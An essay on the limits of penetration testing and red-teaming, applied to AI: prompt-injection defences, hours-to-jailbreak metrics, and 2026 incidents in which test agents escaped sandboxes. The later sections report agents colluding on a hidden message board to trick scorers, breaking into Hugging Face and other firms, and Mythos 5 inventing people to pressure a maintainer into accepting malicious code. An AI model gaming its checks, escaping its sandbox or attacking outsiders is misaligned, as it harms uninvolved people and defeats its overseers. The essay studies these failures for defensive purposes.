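Security specialists call the cycle of breaking in, repairing the flaw and breaking in again "penetrate and patch". James Anderson rejected this approach in a 1972 study. Marcus Ranum, who designed some of the early commercial firewalls, included it in his 2005 essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*. He argued that if it worked, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs by then. He considered a system badly designed if it needed a repair for every new attack. He preferred programs such as the mail servers Postfix and qmail, whose developers had divided them into parts with limited powers so that a flaw in one part did not expose the rest.

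The repairs to Internet Explorer may have helped even though, as Ranum said, it still had plenty of bugs. Microsoft kept adding code to it, and without repairs attackers could have kept using the easiest flaws. The OpenBSD figures suggest that repairs can leave fewer and fewer flaws in old code if people search hard enough. Ranum's point about design is harder to answer. A test report usually describes individual flaws, and a company can repair every one without asking why its programmers keep making the same mistake.

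The payroll company could send every request for an employee's document through one small piece of code that checks whose document it is, instead of adding the missing check to one page after another. Then a programmer who forgot about permissions on a new page would do no harm. Ross Anderson pointed out that this kind of repair changes his calculation. If 90% of a product's vulnerabilities are of one type and a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) blocks them all, they count as a single vulnerability. The defender no longer has to find each one before the attacker does.

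### Removing memory errors

Programs in C and C++ can read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data, and attackers have exploited such mistakes for decades. Languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of them, either by rejecting the faulty program or by stopping it when it tries to reach the wrong memory. Google began writing much of Android's new code in such languages. It reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

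Google did this without rewriting most of the old code. It argued that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code and become rarer as code ages, so it could get most of the benefit by writing only new code in a different language. This strategy depends on the decline that Ozment and Schechter found in OpenBSD, because if vulnerabilities kept appearing in old code at a constant rate, Google would have had to replace it.

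Programmers who switch to Rust have to learn a new language and connect the new code to the old, and a complete rewrite can introduce mistakes the old program never had. Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its checks where they need direct control of memory, and errors can return in that code.

Other kinds of flaws remain. The payslip flaw could exist in any language, because the server runs its program as written. A vulnerability that the curl project disclosed in 2024, after nearly 25 years, was also a logic mistake that had nothing to do with C, according to a summary on daily.dev. The benefit also depends on the program. *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs*, a small informal analysis, found that the share of security bugs caused by memory errors was less than half as large in OpenBSD as Microsoft and Mozilla had reported for their own software.

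The Firefox scan tested some defences of this broader kind. Mythos repeatedly tried to escape the browser's sandbox, which isolates websites from the rest of the computer, by tampering with the basic objects from which JavaScript programs build others. According to The Decoder, these attempts failed because Mozilla had changed the browser's design years earlier to stop that type of attack. But Mythos got past RLBox, an extra sandbox that Mozilla uses to contain flaws in other people's code. A design meant to block a whole class of attacks can itself have flaws, so it needs testing too.

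### Keeping instructions and data apart

For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a patch is training the model on the attacks testers have found. Defences of this kind failed against adaptive attacks. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which plans an agent's actions in advance and divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program.

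Suppose a clerk asks the system to email an invoice's total to the finance manager. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that opens the invoice, extracts the total and sends it to the manager. A second model reads the invoice and returns the total, but it can't send email or use any other tool. Text hidden in the invoice may mislead the second model but not the first, because the first doesn't read the invoice.

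Deciding the steps in advance isn't enough if an attacker controls the data they use. If the clerk asks the system to send a document to the address on an invoice, the attacker may have written that address. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each action, the ordinary program checks this record against the company's rules. If only employees may see salary data, the program blocks sending the salary list to an outside address, even if both models have made mistakes.

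CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues also used, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. The company has to write the rules, and it will probably get some of them wrong. Rules that are too loose can let the system send data to the wrong person, while overly strict ones make it ask clerks for permission so often that they may start approving requests without reading them.

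CaMeL doesn't ensure that the information is true, either. An attacker who writes a false total in the invoice can still get the second model to report it, and the system will email that figure to the finance manager as the clerk requested. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe side channels, in which an attacker infers private information from what the system does without receiving it directly. For example, if the program opens an outside web page only when an employee earns more than a certain amount, the page's owner can learn something about the salary by checking for a visit.

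## Where does the comparison with other engineering fail?

Boeing tested the wings of one 777 until they broke, and learned something about the strength of the wings on every other 777. A red team exercise on a payroll server reveals much less about how hard that server is to break into. The inference from the tested wings to the others depended on five conditions, and security meets none of them completely.

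### No unit for attacks

The payroll company can test to failure how much traffic its server handles. Its engineers send more and more requests per second until the server stops responding, perhaps at 4,000. They can count the requests, and a server that handles one rate will also handle any lower rate, so they learn before payday whether they need another machine. This is much like the wing test, but nobody has found a similar scale for attacks.

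In *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics* (2006), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, compared software with walls. Builders know that a certain wood-framed wall, filled with mineral wool and covered with fire-resistant plasterboard, has a fire rating of one hour, and that a thicker version has a rating of two. Bellovin wanted a similar rating for software security, but reluctantly concluded that none existed and that none could without a major change in technology.

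Attackers' hours are hard to add up into a measure of security, though they seem the obvious unit. Twenty novices may spend a month guessing passwords without getting in, while a tester who notices that payslips are numbered needs an hour. *Measuring Security*, by Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans, points out that any security metric depends on assumptions and abstractions. The main assumption here is about who is attacking, and a figure based on the novices would badly mislead a company facing the tester.

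Andrew Jaquith took the other side in a debate reported by USENIX, an association of computing researchers. He admitted that measurement without models would not be enough in the end, but he urged people to "get started measuring something". The payroll company could record how many days it takes to install an update, or how long alerts go unread. These figures would help it run its defences, but they wouldn't show how much attack the server can withstand. Jaquith's advice is therefore sensible but doesn't refute Bellovin.

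### One wrong line

A wing that holds 150% of its limit load will also hold 149%, but software that handles one input correctly may fail on a nearly identical one. Suppose an employee always gets the correct response from a payroll server when he requests his own payslip, number 1041, but can read a colleague's by requesting 1042. Tests with 1041 would never reveal the flaw, however often they were repeated. Bellovin called software brittle because "one bug can shatter it". He argued that all software has bugs, so security software has them too, and some will be security flaws. Nobody can calculate how long a clever attacker will need to find one.

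Even a small program can have a flaw that specialists miss. Computers prove their identity to each other with cryptographic protocols, which may consist of only two to five messages. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a three-message protocol that Needham helped design. A dishonest computer could pass messages between two honest ones and convince one of them that it was the other, much as someone might try to beat a grandmaster at postal chess by playing two at once and sending each one's moves to the other. Specialists missed this flaw for 17 years. The fix was to put the parties' names in the messages.

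An engineer who has doubts about a beam can make it thicker. Defenders usually add another layer of protection, but Bellovin thought this gained them little. Suppose an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to get past each of two layers. If he can tell when he has passed the first, he needs about 2,000 attempts. If he has to pass both with the same attempt, and learns nothing until he does, he needs about a million (1,000 × 1,000). Most layered defences are closer to the first case, because a layer no longer hinders an attacker who has passed it. Bellovin wanted a way of combining layers that would add more than their separate strengths, or software that could close a hole behind the attacker.

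Bellovin also described each layer as very weak, which seems too pessimistic for a network with alert defenders. The water utility's defenders stopped CISA's first intrusion within 20 minutes. However, Bellovin thought that detection would be too slow against an automated attack. CISA's testers were people, so the utility's success doesn't show whether defenders could stop an automated attack in time.

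### Copies that fail together

Two 777s differ slightly, but copies of a payroll program are identical and share every flaw. Suppose 1,000 companies each face a 1% chance each year that a thief will find a way into their payroll program and rob every company that uses it. On average, ten companies will be robbed a year, whether they share one program or each have their own. With separate programs, the number will usually be between 4 and 16. With a shared program, it will on average be zero in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 in the other. Several years without a theft are therefore weak evidence that a widely used program is secure.

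Software also changes much more often than aircraft do. Schneier warned in *Why Computers Are Insecure* (1999) that a security review of version 1.0 reveals little about version 1.1. Karger and Schell found a hardware flaw in Multics that an engineering change had introduced, so a test of the earlier processor could not have found it. When a company rents access to an AI model, the developer may have replaced the model since the last red team exercise.

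An unchanged program can become insecure in new surroundings. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* explains that "system" can mean a single smartcard or a whole organisation, including its staff and customers. Manufacturers tend to test the card, but businesses depend on everything around it. Some security-certified products failed badly when a customer ran a particular application on them. Aircraft engineers have this problem too. Boeing's test of the 787 wing box, for example, missed a weakness where the wing met the body.

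Identical copies do make repairs easier, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can repair it for all users at once. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) points out that this is impossible for open-weight models, because the developer no longer controls the copies.

### An opponent who studies the design

Anderson and Needham described network security as programming Satan's computer, a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier contrasted this with programming Murphy's computer, which fails at random. Aircraft engineers deal with random problems such as gusts, which no attacker controls.

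A British bank discovered the difference after it set up its cash machines to work at night, while its main computers were busy. It wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that the machine could check it without contacting the bank. Nothing linked the PIN to the account number, so a thief with card-encoding equipment found that he could change the account number on his own card to somebody else's. He could then use his own PIN to withdraw the victim's money, without breaking the encryption. He taught other criminals the method, and the bank had to make its machines check every withdrawal online.

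Attackers can also rehearse and adapt their attacks. In *Human Adversaries* (2016), the pseudonymous security blogger scriptjunkie remarked that gravity will never send a team to cut the cables of a bridge that stays up. Attackers, by contrast, try their malicious programs on every security product the victim might use, and keep changing the programs until no product detects them. A product that stops every known attack may therefore stop far fewer a year later, partly because attackers had to find a way past it. An undated post by a member of Microsoft's security staff, *What is it that makes security hard?*, explained that the company updated its rules for secure development twice a year as it learned about new attacks.

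Attackers also choose when to strike. The payroll company ruled out testing in the two days before payday, because a mistake then could leave 400 people unpaid. A thief might choose those two days, when the clerks are busiest and the most money is about to move.

But few real attackers are as capable as Satan. Anderson and Needham cited surveys of banks and electricity meters which found that most security failures came from people exploiting design and management blunders. One meter system protected the amount of money stored on a prepayment token but not the price per unit, so somebody could set the price to a fraction of a cent and the meter would run almost forever. Most thieves who write to the payroll clerks have probably sent the same email to thousands of companies and know nothing about this one. Against them, last year's success rate may be a reasonable guide to next month's.

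Anderson defended part of the comparison in the same textbook chapter, writing that civil engineers learn much more from the one bridge that falls than from the hundred that stay up, and that the same is true of security. He is right about learning from failures. After the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in a moderate wind in 1940, engineers began to test bridge designs in wind tunnels, and everybody who designed a cash machine after the bank fraud could learn to link the PIN to the account. His argument supports attacking a system to find flaws, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate the system's strength that way, because attackers, unlike the wind, look for another weakness after one is fixed.

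### A specimen that notices the test

Volkswagen had to program its cars to recognise an emissions test, whereas an AI model might learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, because its input can contain signs that the task is artificial.

AISI used an automatic monitor to check over 2,700 transcripts of its own tests. In a few cases, a model noticed it was being evaluated and behaved differently. The monitor found no model that wrote about deliberately underperforming, though it could have missed one that deliberately underperformed without writing about it. A few such cases would hardly change an average score, but they matter more in a search for rare failures, where the whole result may depend on a handful of transcripts.

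### Rating a safe by the minute

Safe-makers had the same difficulties with attackers and still found a useful measure. UL, a US testing company, gives a safe a TL-30 rating if its experts can't get through the door within 30 minutes using drills, saws and similar tools. The experts study the safe's construction first, and the clock runs only while a tool is working on the door. The rating describes the resources needed to break a system, such as time, money, skill or computation.

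A safe that resists a burglar for 30 minutes is useful because guards will come. If they arrive ten minutes after an alarm, the safe has a margin of 20 minutes. Without an alarm, the burglar can work all weekend. Anderson wrote that burglars could cut into a bank's strongroom in a couple of minutes with an abrasive wheel, and that banks therefore relied mainly on alarms. They encrypted the alarm signal so that a burglar couldn't send a false message that all was well.

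Cryptographers measure the difficulty of an attack by the computation it requires. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key of the old Data Encryption Standard in 56 hours. The key had 56 bits, and the machine could have tried every possible key in about nine days. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, so there are 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21, times as many possible keys. An attacker who had to try them all would need about 1.2 × 10^20 years with the same machine, and 1.2 × 10^14 years with one a million times faster.

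Neither measure covers the whole system. A safe's rating doesn't apply to a thief with a copied key, and Anderson and Needham noted that real attackers rarely try to break the cipher itself. The margin can also shrink suddenly when someone invents a better cutting tool or finds a mathematical shortcut. Still, a bank can compare two safes by their ratings, and Bellovin would have welcomed a similar measure for software.

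### Hours to a jailbreak

AISI has applied this idea to AI models. Its experts pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's trends report compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported a similar 2026 test in which AISI tried to get OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to help with cyberattacks.

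Anthropic ran trials with many more people to test its classifiers, separate models that screen the questions put to a chatbot and its answers in order to block requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single jailbreak to make a model protected by a prototype answer ten forbidden questions. The prototype refused far too many harmless requests. In February 2025 Anthropic put a more permissive version online for about a week and challenged the public to get past eight levels.

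| Test | Attackers | Time spent | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, biological misuse (AISI) | AISI's experts | 10 minutes | Yes, already public |
| Model released six months later (AISI) | AISI's experts | Over 7 hours | Yes, a new one |
| GPT-5.5, cyber misuse (The Decoder) | AISI's experts | 6 hours | Yes |
| Anthropic's prototype | 183 people | Over 3,000 hours in total | None |
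| Anthropic's public challenge | 339 people | About 3,700 hours in total | One |

AISI's first two results measure different things, so the fortyfold increase in time over six months doesn't show how much the safeguards improved. The testers spent 10 minutes finding and applying a public jailbreak for the first model. Somebody else had invented it, and may have needed days. For the second model, the testers spent over 7 hours inventing a jailbreak themselves. If they had published it, the next attacker might have needed only 10 minutes there too. Some of the improvement must be real, because the public jailbreak that worked on the first model was evidently not enough for the second.

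Anthropic's totals are even harder to compare with AISI's. The public challenge took attackers about 3,700 hours, roughly 500 times as long as AISI's 7-hour jailbreak, but that total includes many people who tried for a while and gave up. A week has only 168 hours, so the person who found the universal jailbreak can't have spent more than about a twentieth of the total. For a developer who wants to know what a skilled attacker would need, that person's hours are more useful than the total.

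AISI's experts may also have an easier task than a criminal. OpenAI says that, for tests of its biological safeguards, it gave them versions of the model with some guardrails removed and let them read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations for misuse. It also switched off some safeguards and penalties so that they could examine each part, or in Bellovin's terms each layer, separately. An outsider has to guess which layer stopped him, and he may lose his account while he does so. This resembles the burglar's problem with the alarm, and if AISI's experts don't face it, the time they take may understate how long a criminal would need.

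Xander Davies, who leads this work at AISI, called hours "a pretty rough metric". In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's results, he showed how much the number varies. The team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different developers took from 30 minutes to five hours. A developer that reported only its best-defended subject would mislead readers about the rest.

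Computation could serve as another unit, as it does for ciphers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, a document about the safety of that model, reports that the company spent over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which would take a single processor 80 years. But this figure measures how much OpenAI searched, not how much computation a successful jailbreak takes. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* later described the company's newest model as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came partly from new rounds of automated attacks and partly from jailbreaks found in earlier tests, which provide only a static test.

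### How the margin disappears

A burglar who has learned to open a TL-30 safe still needs tools and about half an hour to open the next one, but a jailbreak is text that anybody can copy. Suppose one person spends 7 hours finding a universal jailbreak and 99 others each need 10 minutes to find and use it. The average time is about 14 minutes per person, and it approaches 10 minutes as more people use the jailbreak. Anderson and Needham described the same problem in pay television, where somebody with a valid card for one system posted a record of the card's messages on the internet, and people without a subscription used it to decrypt programmes they had recorded.

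When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the margin therefore depends on how quickly the developer learns of a jailbreak and blocks it. OpenAI reproduces reported jailbreaks, changes its safeguards and tests again, much as the payroll company would repair a flaw and ask for a retest. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI made several updates, but The Decoder reported that AISI could not verify the final version. Open-weight models often have no margin to restore, because users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any filters.

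Attackers also improve while the model stays the same. Davies said that each time defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours an expert needed for an attack in 2025 may therefore overstate the effort the same attack would take a year later.

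In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), Alexander Panfilov and colleagues studied how attack success depends on the abilities of the attacker and the target. They had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 500 attacker-target pairings. They measured ability by converting each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, to log-odds. A model that answers half the questions correctly has odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. One that answers 80% correctly has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.39. The capability gap is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's, so it is −1.39 when the weaker of these two models attacks the stronger.

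More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. For a given target, the log-odds of success rose roughly linearly with the capability gap between attacker and target. Suppose the slope is 1, and an attacker that scores 50% on the exam succeeds against a certain target 20% of the time. An attacker that scores 80% would then succeed against the same, unchanged target 50% of the time.

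People don't improve as fast as models do, so human testers may find fewer and fewer jailbreaks in new models. Their failure would show that the models had become too hard for them to break, but perhaps not that the models were secure against attacks by other models. Meanwhile, an older model still in use would face ever stronger attackers. Any measurement of how long today's attackers take to break a model therefore needs a date, and somebody has to repeat the test.

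AISI's data suggest that the target's ability matters less. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public contest. Ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer has put into them. This doesn't necessarily contradict Panfilov and colleagues, who also varied the attacker. In AISI's comparison, differences in developers' effort could easily hide a moderate effect of ability.

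### Does a security mindset suit AI?

Security engineers have to "think like an alien", as Schneier put it in his foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2001). They look for ways to make something fail while everybody else tries to make it work. People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether its developers need this habit.

In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished two ways of worrying about security. An ordinarily paranoid designer imagines that somebody will steal the password file, so he encrypts it. A designer with a security mindset asks why the server needs to store passwords at all. She stores only scrambled values, which let the server check a password but not recover it, and then looks for a short argument that the design is secure, with as few assumptions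 as possible. Yudkowsky thought a developer who repairs each failure the testers find is closer to the first designer. He also thought a powerful AI system would put pressure on every flaw in its design, because it would search very widely for ways to reach its goals.

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, argued in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that training a model is not a contest with an adversary. A login page has to withstand people who are looking for its flaws, but nobody inside the training process is trying to defeat the developer. Pope therefore thought a flawed method could still produce a model that behaves well. He also thought machine learning differed so much from rocketry and computer security that experience in those fields was a poor guide.

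Much of red teaming does not depend on this dispute. A thief who hides instructions in an invoice is an adversary, however the model acquired its aims. Pope's objection therefore doesn't weaken the case for testing safeguards with adaptive attacks. Nor is people's success at jailbreaking models evidence that training produces hostile ones, because a jailbroken chatbot does what its user wants.

The harder cases are systems that exploit a flaw although nobody meant any harm. One of Nasr and colleagues' attacking models learned to repeat a phrase many times because this raised its score. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyber abilities. These cases support part of Yudkowsky's argument, since a search for high scores can find loopholes much as a thief would. Developers therefore have good reason to examine their scoring rules as suspiciously as they would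 examine other security risks. But cheating on a test doesn't by itself show that a model has a lasting aim of escaping its developers' control.

Yudkowsky has also argued that developers should avoid building a system that would try to defeat its safeguards, rather than trust the safeguards to hold. Pope would probably agree, but he is far more confident that ordinary training can produce a system that wouldn't try. If he is right, a model's mistakes on everyday requests are more like accidental faults than faults an adversary has picked out, and testers can learn a lot by sampling such requests. If a model does search for ways around its tests, testers face an adaptive opponent even when no outsider is attacking.

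## What harm can the tests do?

A carelessly run test could crash the payroll server just before payday. A test can also spread to systems whose owners never agreed to it, reveal useful information to attackers, or lead the company to stop looking for flaws.

### Damage to live systems

A gas company once hired consultants to test its office network. They strayed into a part connected to the system that controlled the pipelines. That system locked up, and the company could not send gas to its customers for four hours. Duggan and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, described the case in *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (2005). In another case they described, somebody sent a simple message to every address on a network to see which machines would respond. A nine-foot robotic arm on that network swung halfway round, but luckily the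 person in the room was out of its reach.

Office computers receive such messages all the time, but the designers of older industrial equipment often didn't allow for them. Testers can avoid the danger by attacking a copy of the system. However, a copy may lack the forgotten accounts and badly chosen settings that let intruders in. The EU's rules for banks require tests on live systems despite the risk. Testers can also do damage by leaving tools behind, as happened in one network that CISA assessed.

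Some tests harm employees rather than computer systems. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy emailed its employees a promise of a $650 holiday bonus, and those who responded later learned that they had failed a phishing test. GoDaddy apologised. The test was realistic, since a criminal might well have sent the same email. But a company also needs employees to report quickly that they have clicked on a phishing link, and they may be slower to do so if they feel their employer has humiliated them.

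### Agents that attacked outsiders

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of organisations that, unlike the gas company, had not agreed to a test.

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. The agents got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test,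 and about 700 of them joined the attack.

In its first announcement, OpenAI said the agents were looking for the test's solutions. According to Greenblatt, the goal that appeared most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many agents already had an answer but expected the scorer to reject it because they had cheated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board during the incident, which suggests that apparently impossible tasks were a major cause of the attack.

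Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, before anyone at OpenAI had connected it with the test. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials but did not tamper with the public models. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI (2026).

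Afterwards, OpenAI restricted access to the model mainly responsible, built stricter sandboxes and began monitoring the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It said its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. This may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI improved them after the incident with this behaviour in mind.

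OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment, Claude could reach the internet.

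In one exercise, a fictional company had the same name as a real website, and Claude attacked the real company and reached several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security firm, and Claude used the firm's credentials to get further into its systems. A third organisation lost control of an application. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

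When there were signs that the targets were real, Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a fault in what the models were trying to do). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it gave more weight to the models' role, citing their motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

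Irregular worked for other developers too. Gold reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that a configuration error by Irregular had given Meta's Muse Spark internet access during a test. The model broke into an unnamed company and reportedly changed its internal systems. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in another Irregular test in May. The public learned of it only in September, from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it hadn't needed to announce the case because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini did stop each time, but only after getting in. Google also said that it had made sure the three companies knew, and that Irregular had changed its testing.

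Irregular later traced its customers' cases, including a separate one at OpenAI, to a single problem in one test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. Whichever account is right, four developers had relied on the same supplier, so their tests failed together.

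The UK's AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. In July it ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all, with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found that the actions caused no real-world harm, and its own internal systems stayed sealed off from the agents. It ended the runs within an hour of a security alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier.

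Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. The runs were not fully independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In October Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The replays started from a situation that had already led to an attack once, so the 83% figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would attack outsiders in other tests. The difference between the models still suggests that the cause lay partly in Mythos 5 and not only in AISI's test setup. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

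AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access in a test, and is adding monitors that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic paused outside testers' cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. Testers have to confirm before each test that the sandbox is sealed and that the task has a solution. They also have to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If testers instead say there is no internet access and are wrong, the model has reason to treat everything it finds as part of the exercise.

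### What to tell and whom

A successful test produces a description of how to break into something. If the testers find the payslip flaw, they only need to tell the payroll company. But a flaw in widely used software affects thousands of owners, and some thieves will also read whatever the testers publish to warn them. *The Times* expressed the same worry about lock-picking in 1851.

Most security researchers now follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to write a patch and publishes the details afterwards. OpenAI used this process to report the flaws that its agents had exploited. Finders usually set a deadline, since a maker that faces no publicity may never fix the flaw. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws, allows 90 days, and if the patch arrives in time it normally waits another 30 so that people can install it.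 If attackers are already using the flaw, it allows seven days. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports between finders and makers, normally publishes after 45 days.

The rediscovery rate gives a rough idea of the risk of waiting. The two studies from 2017 estimated that outsiders find between 5.7% and 20% of flaws within a year. If they do so at a steady pace, they find between 1% and 5% within 90 days. That seems a reasonable risk to take for a patch. The risk is probably rising, though, because many people now run the same AI tools on the same programs, as curl's duplicate reports show.

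The strongest recent argument for publishing comes from the 2026 incidents. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July, and Anthropic began its search two days later. By the end of the month, Irregular had notified the other developers. Without the announcements, Anthropic might not have looked, and the organisations that its models had broken into might still not know. But Anthropic only needed to know that agents had got out of a test, not to have a working exploit, and OpenAI could reveal the escape without helping an attacker much.

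Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations concerned and promised to release one with light redactions. A transcript shows how to break into a real company, which may not have finished its repairs. But outsiders who can't read the transcripts have to trust Anthropic's account of them. Independent reviewers can help if they have full access. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts and did not pay them, but their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour around the attack. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how far the break-in had gone.

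Private findings can leak, too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Attackers have good reason to try again if a testing organisation keeps a collection of unpublished jailbreaks.

Coordinated disclosure works poorly for jailbreaks. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to compute strings of text that also worked on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They informed the companies before publishing, and argued that any determined team would have discovered the method. The companies could block the published strings, but a program could generate new ones. A software maker can usually correct the faulty code, whereas a developer who trains a model to refuse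 one jailbreak may leave many similar ones working. A 90-day deadline only postpones the problem if there is still no real repair when it expires. The finder may also have to notify a dozen developers, and downloaded copies of open-weight models will stay unrepaired.

Testers can publish success rates and a general description of their attacks, and send the exact text only to developers. Dziemian and colleagues published attacks on Qwen that had failed on closed models. This gave researchers something to study at little risk to the closed models' users, but left people who run agents on Qwen less protected.

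Withholding help from attackers can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face wanted to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 actions the intruder had taken, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. The agents that attacked it had been running with reduced safeguards.

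### Stopping after a passed test

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped from, but the tests did not reveal the previously unknown flaws that the agents found. OpenAI didn't describe the tests, so outsiders can't judge how much confidence they deserved.

A team at OpenAI had also seen warning signs in late May, when agents used a message board and reached the internet, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several such signals that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. After the outage, OpenAI closed a known route to greater privileges and rebuilt the affected service. These repairs fixed particular flaws, but OpenAI resumed its tests as if the whole sandbox were now safe. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

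AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admitted that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic's search for incidents was also incomplete, because the 141,006 runs did not include every run with internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR's initial scan of its own tests has found no evidence of agents attacking outsiders. Since Anthropic's search missed a break-in, METR's result offers only limited reassurance until its fuller review is done.

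Suppose the payroll company thinks it has a 10% chance of a break-in each year. A break-in would cost $400,000, or $200,000 if a monitoring service raised the alarm in time, so the service saves $20,000 a year on average. After a clean penetration test, the company lowers its estimate to 8%, and the service now saves $16,000. The test result justifies cancelling the service only if the service costs between $16,000 and $20,000 a year. If it costs $5,000 and the directors cancel it because the testers found nothing, they save $5,000 a year but add $16,000 a year to the expected losses. The company would have been better off without the test, even if the testers did it competently.

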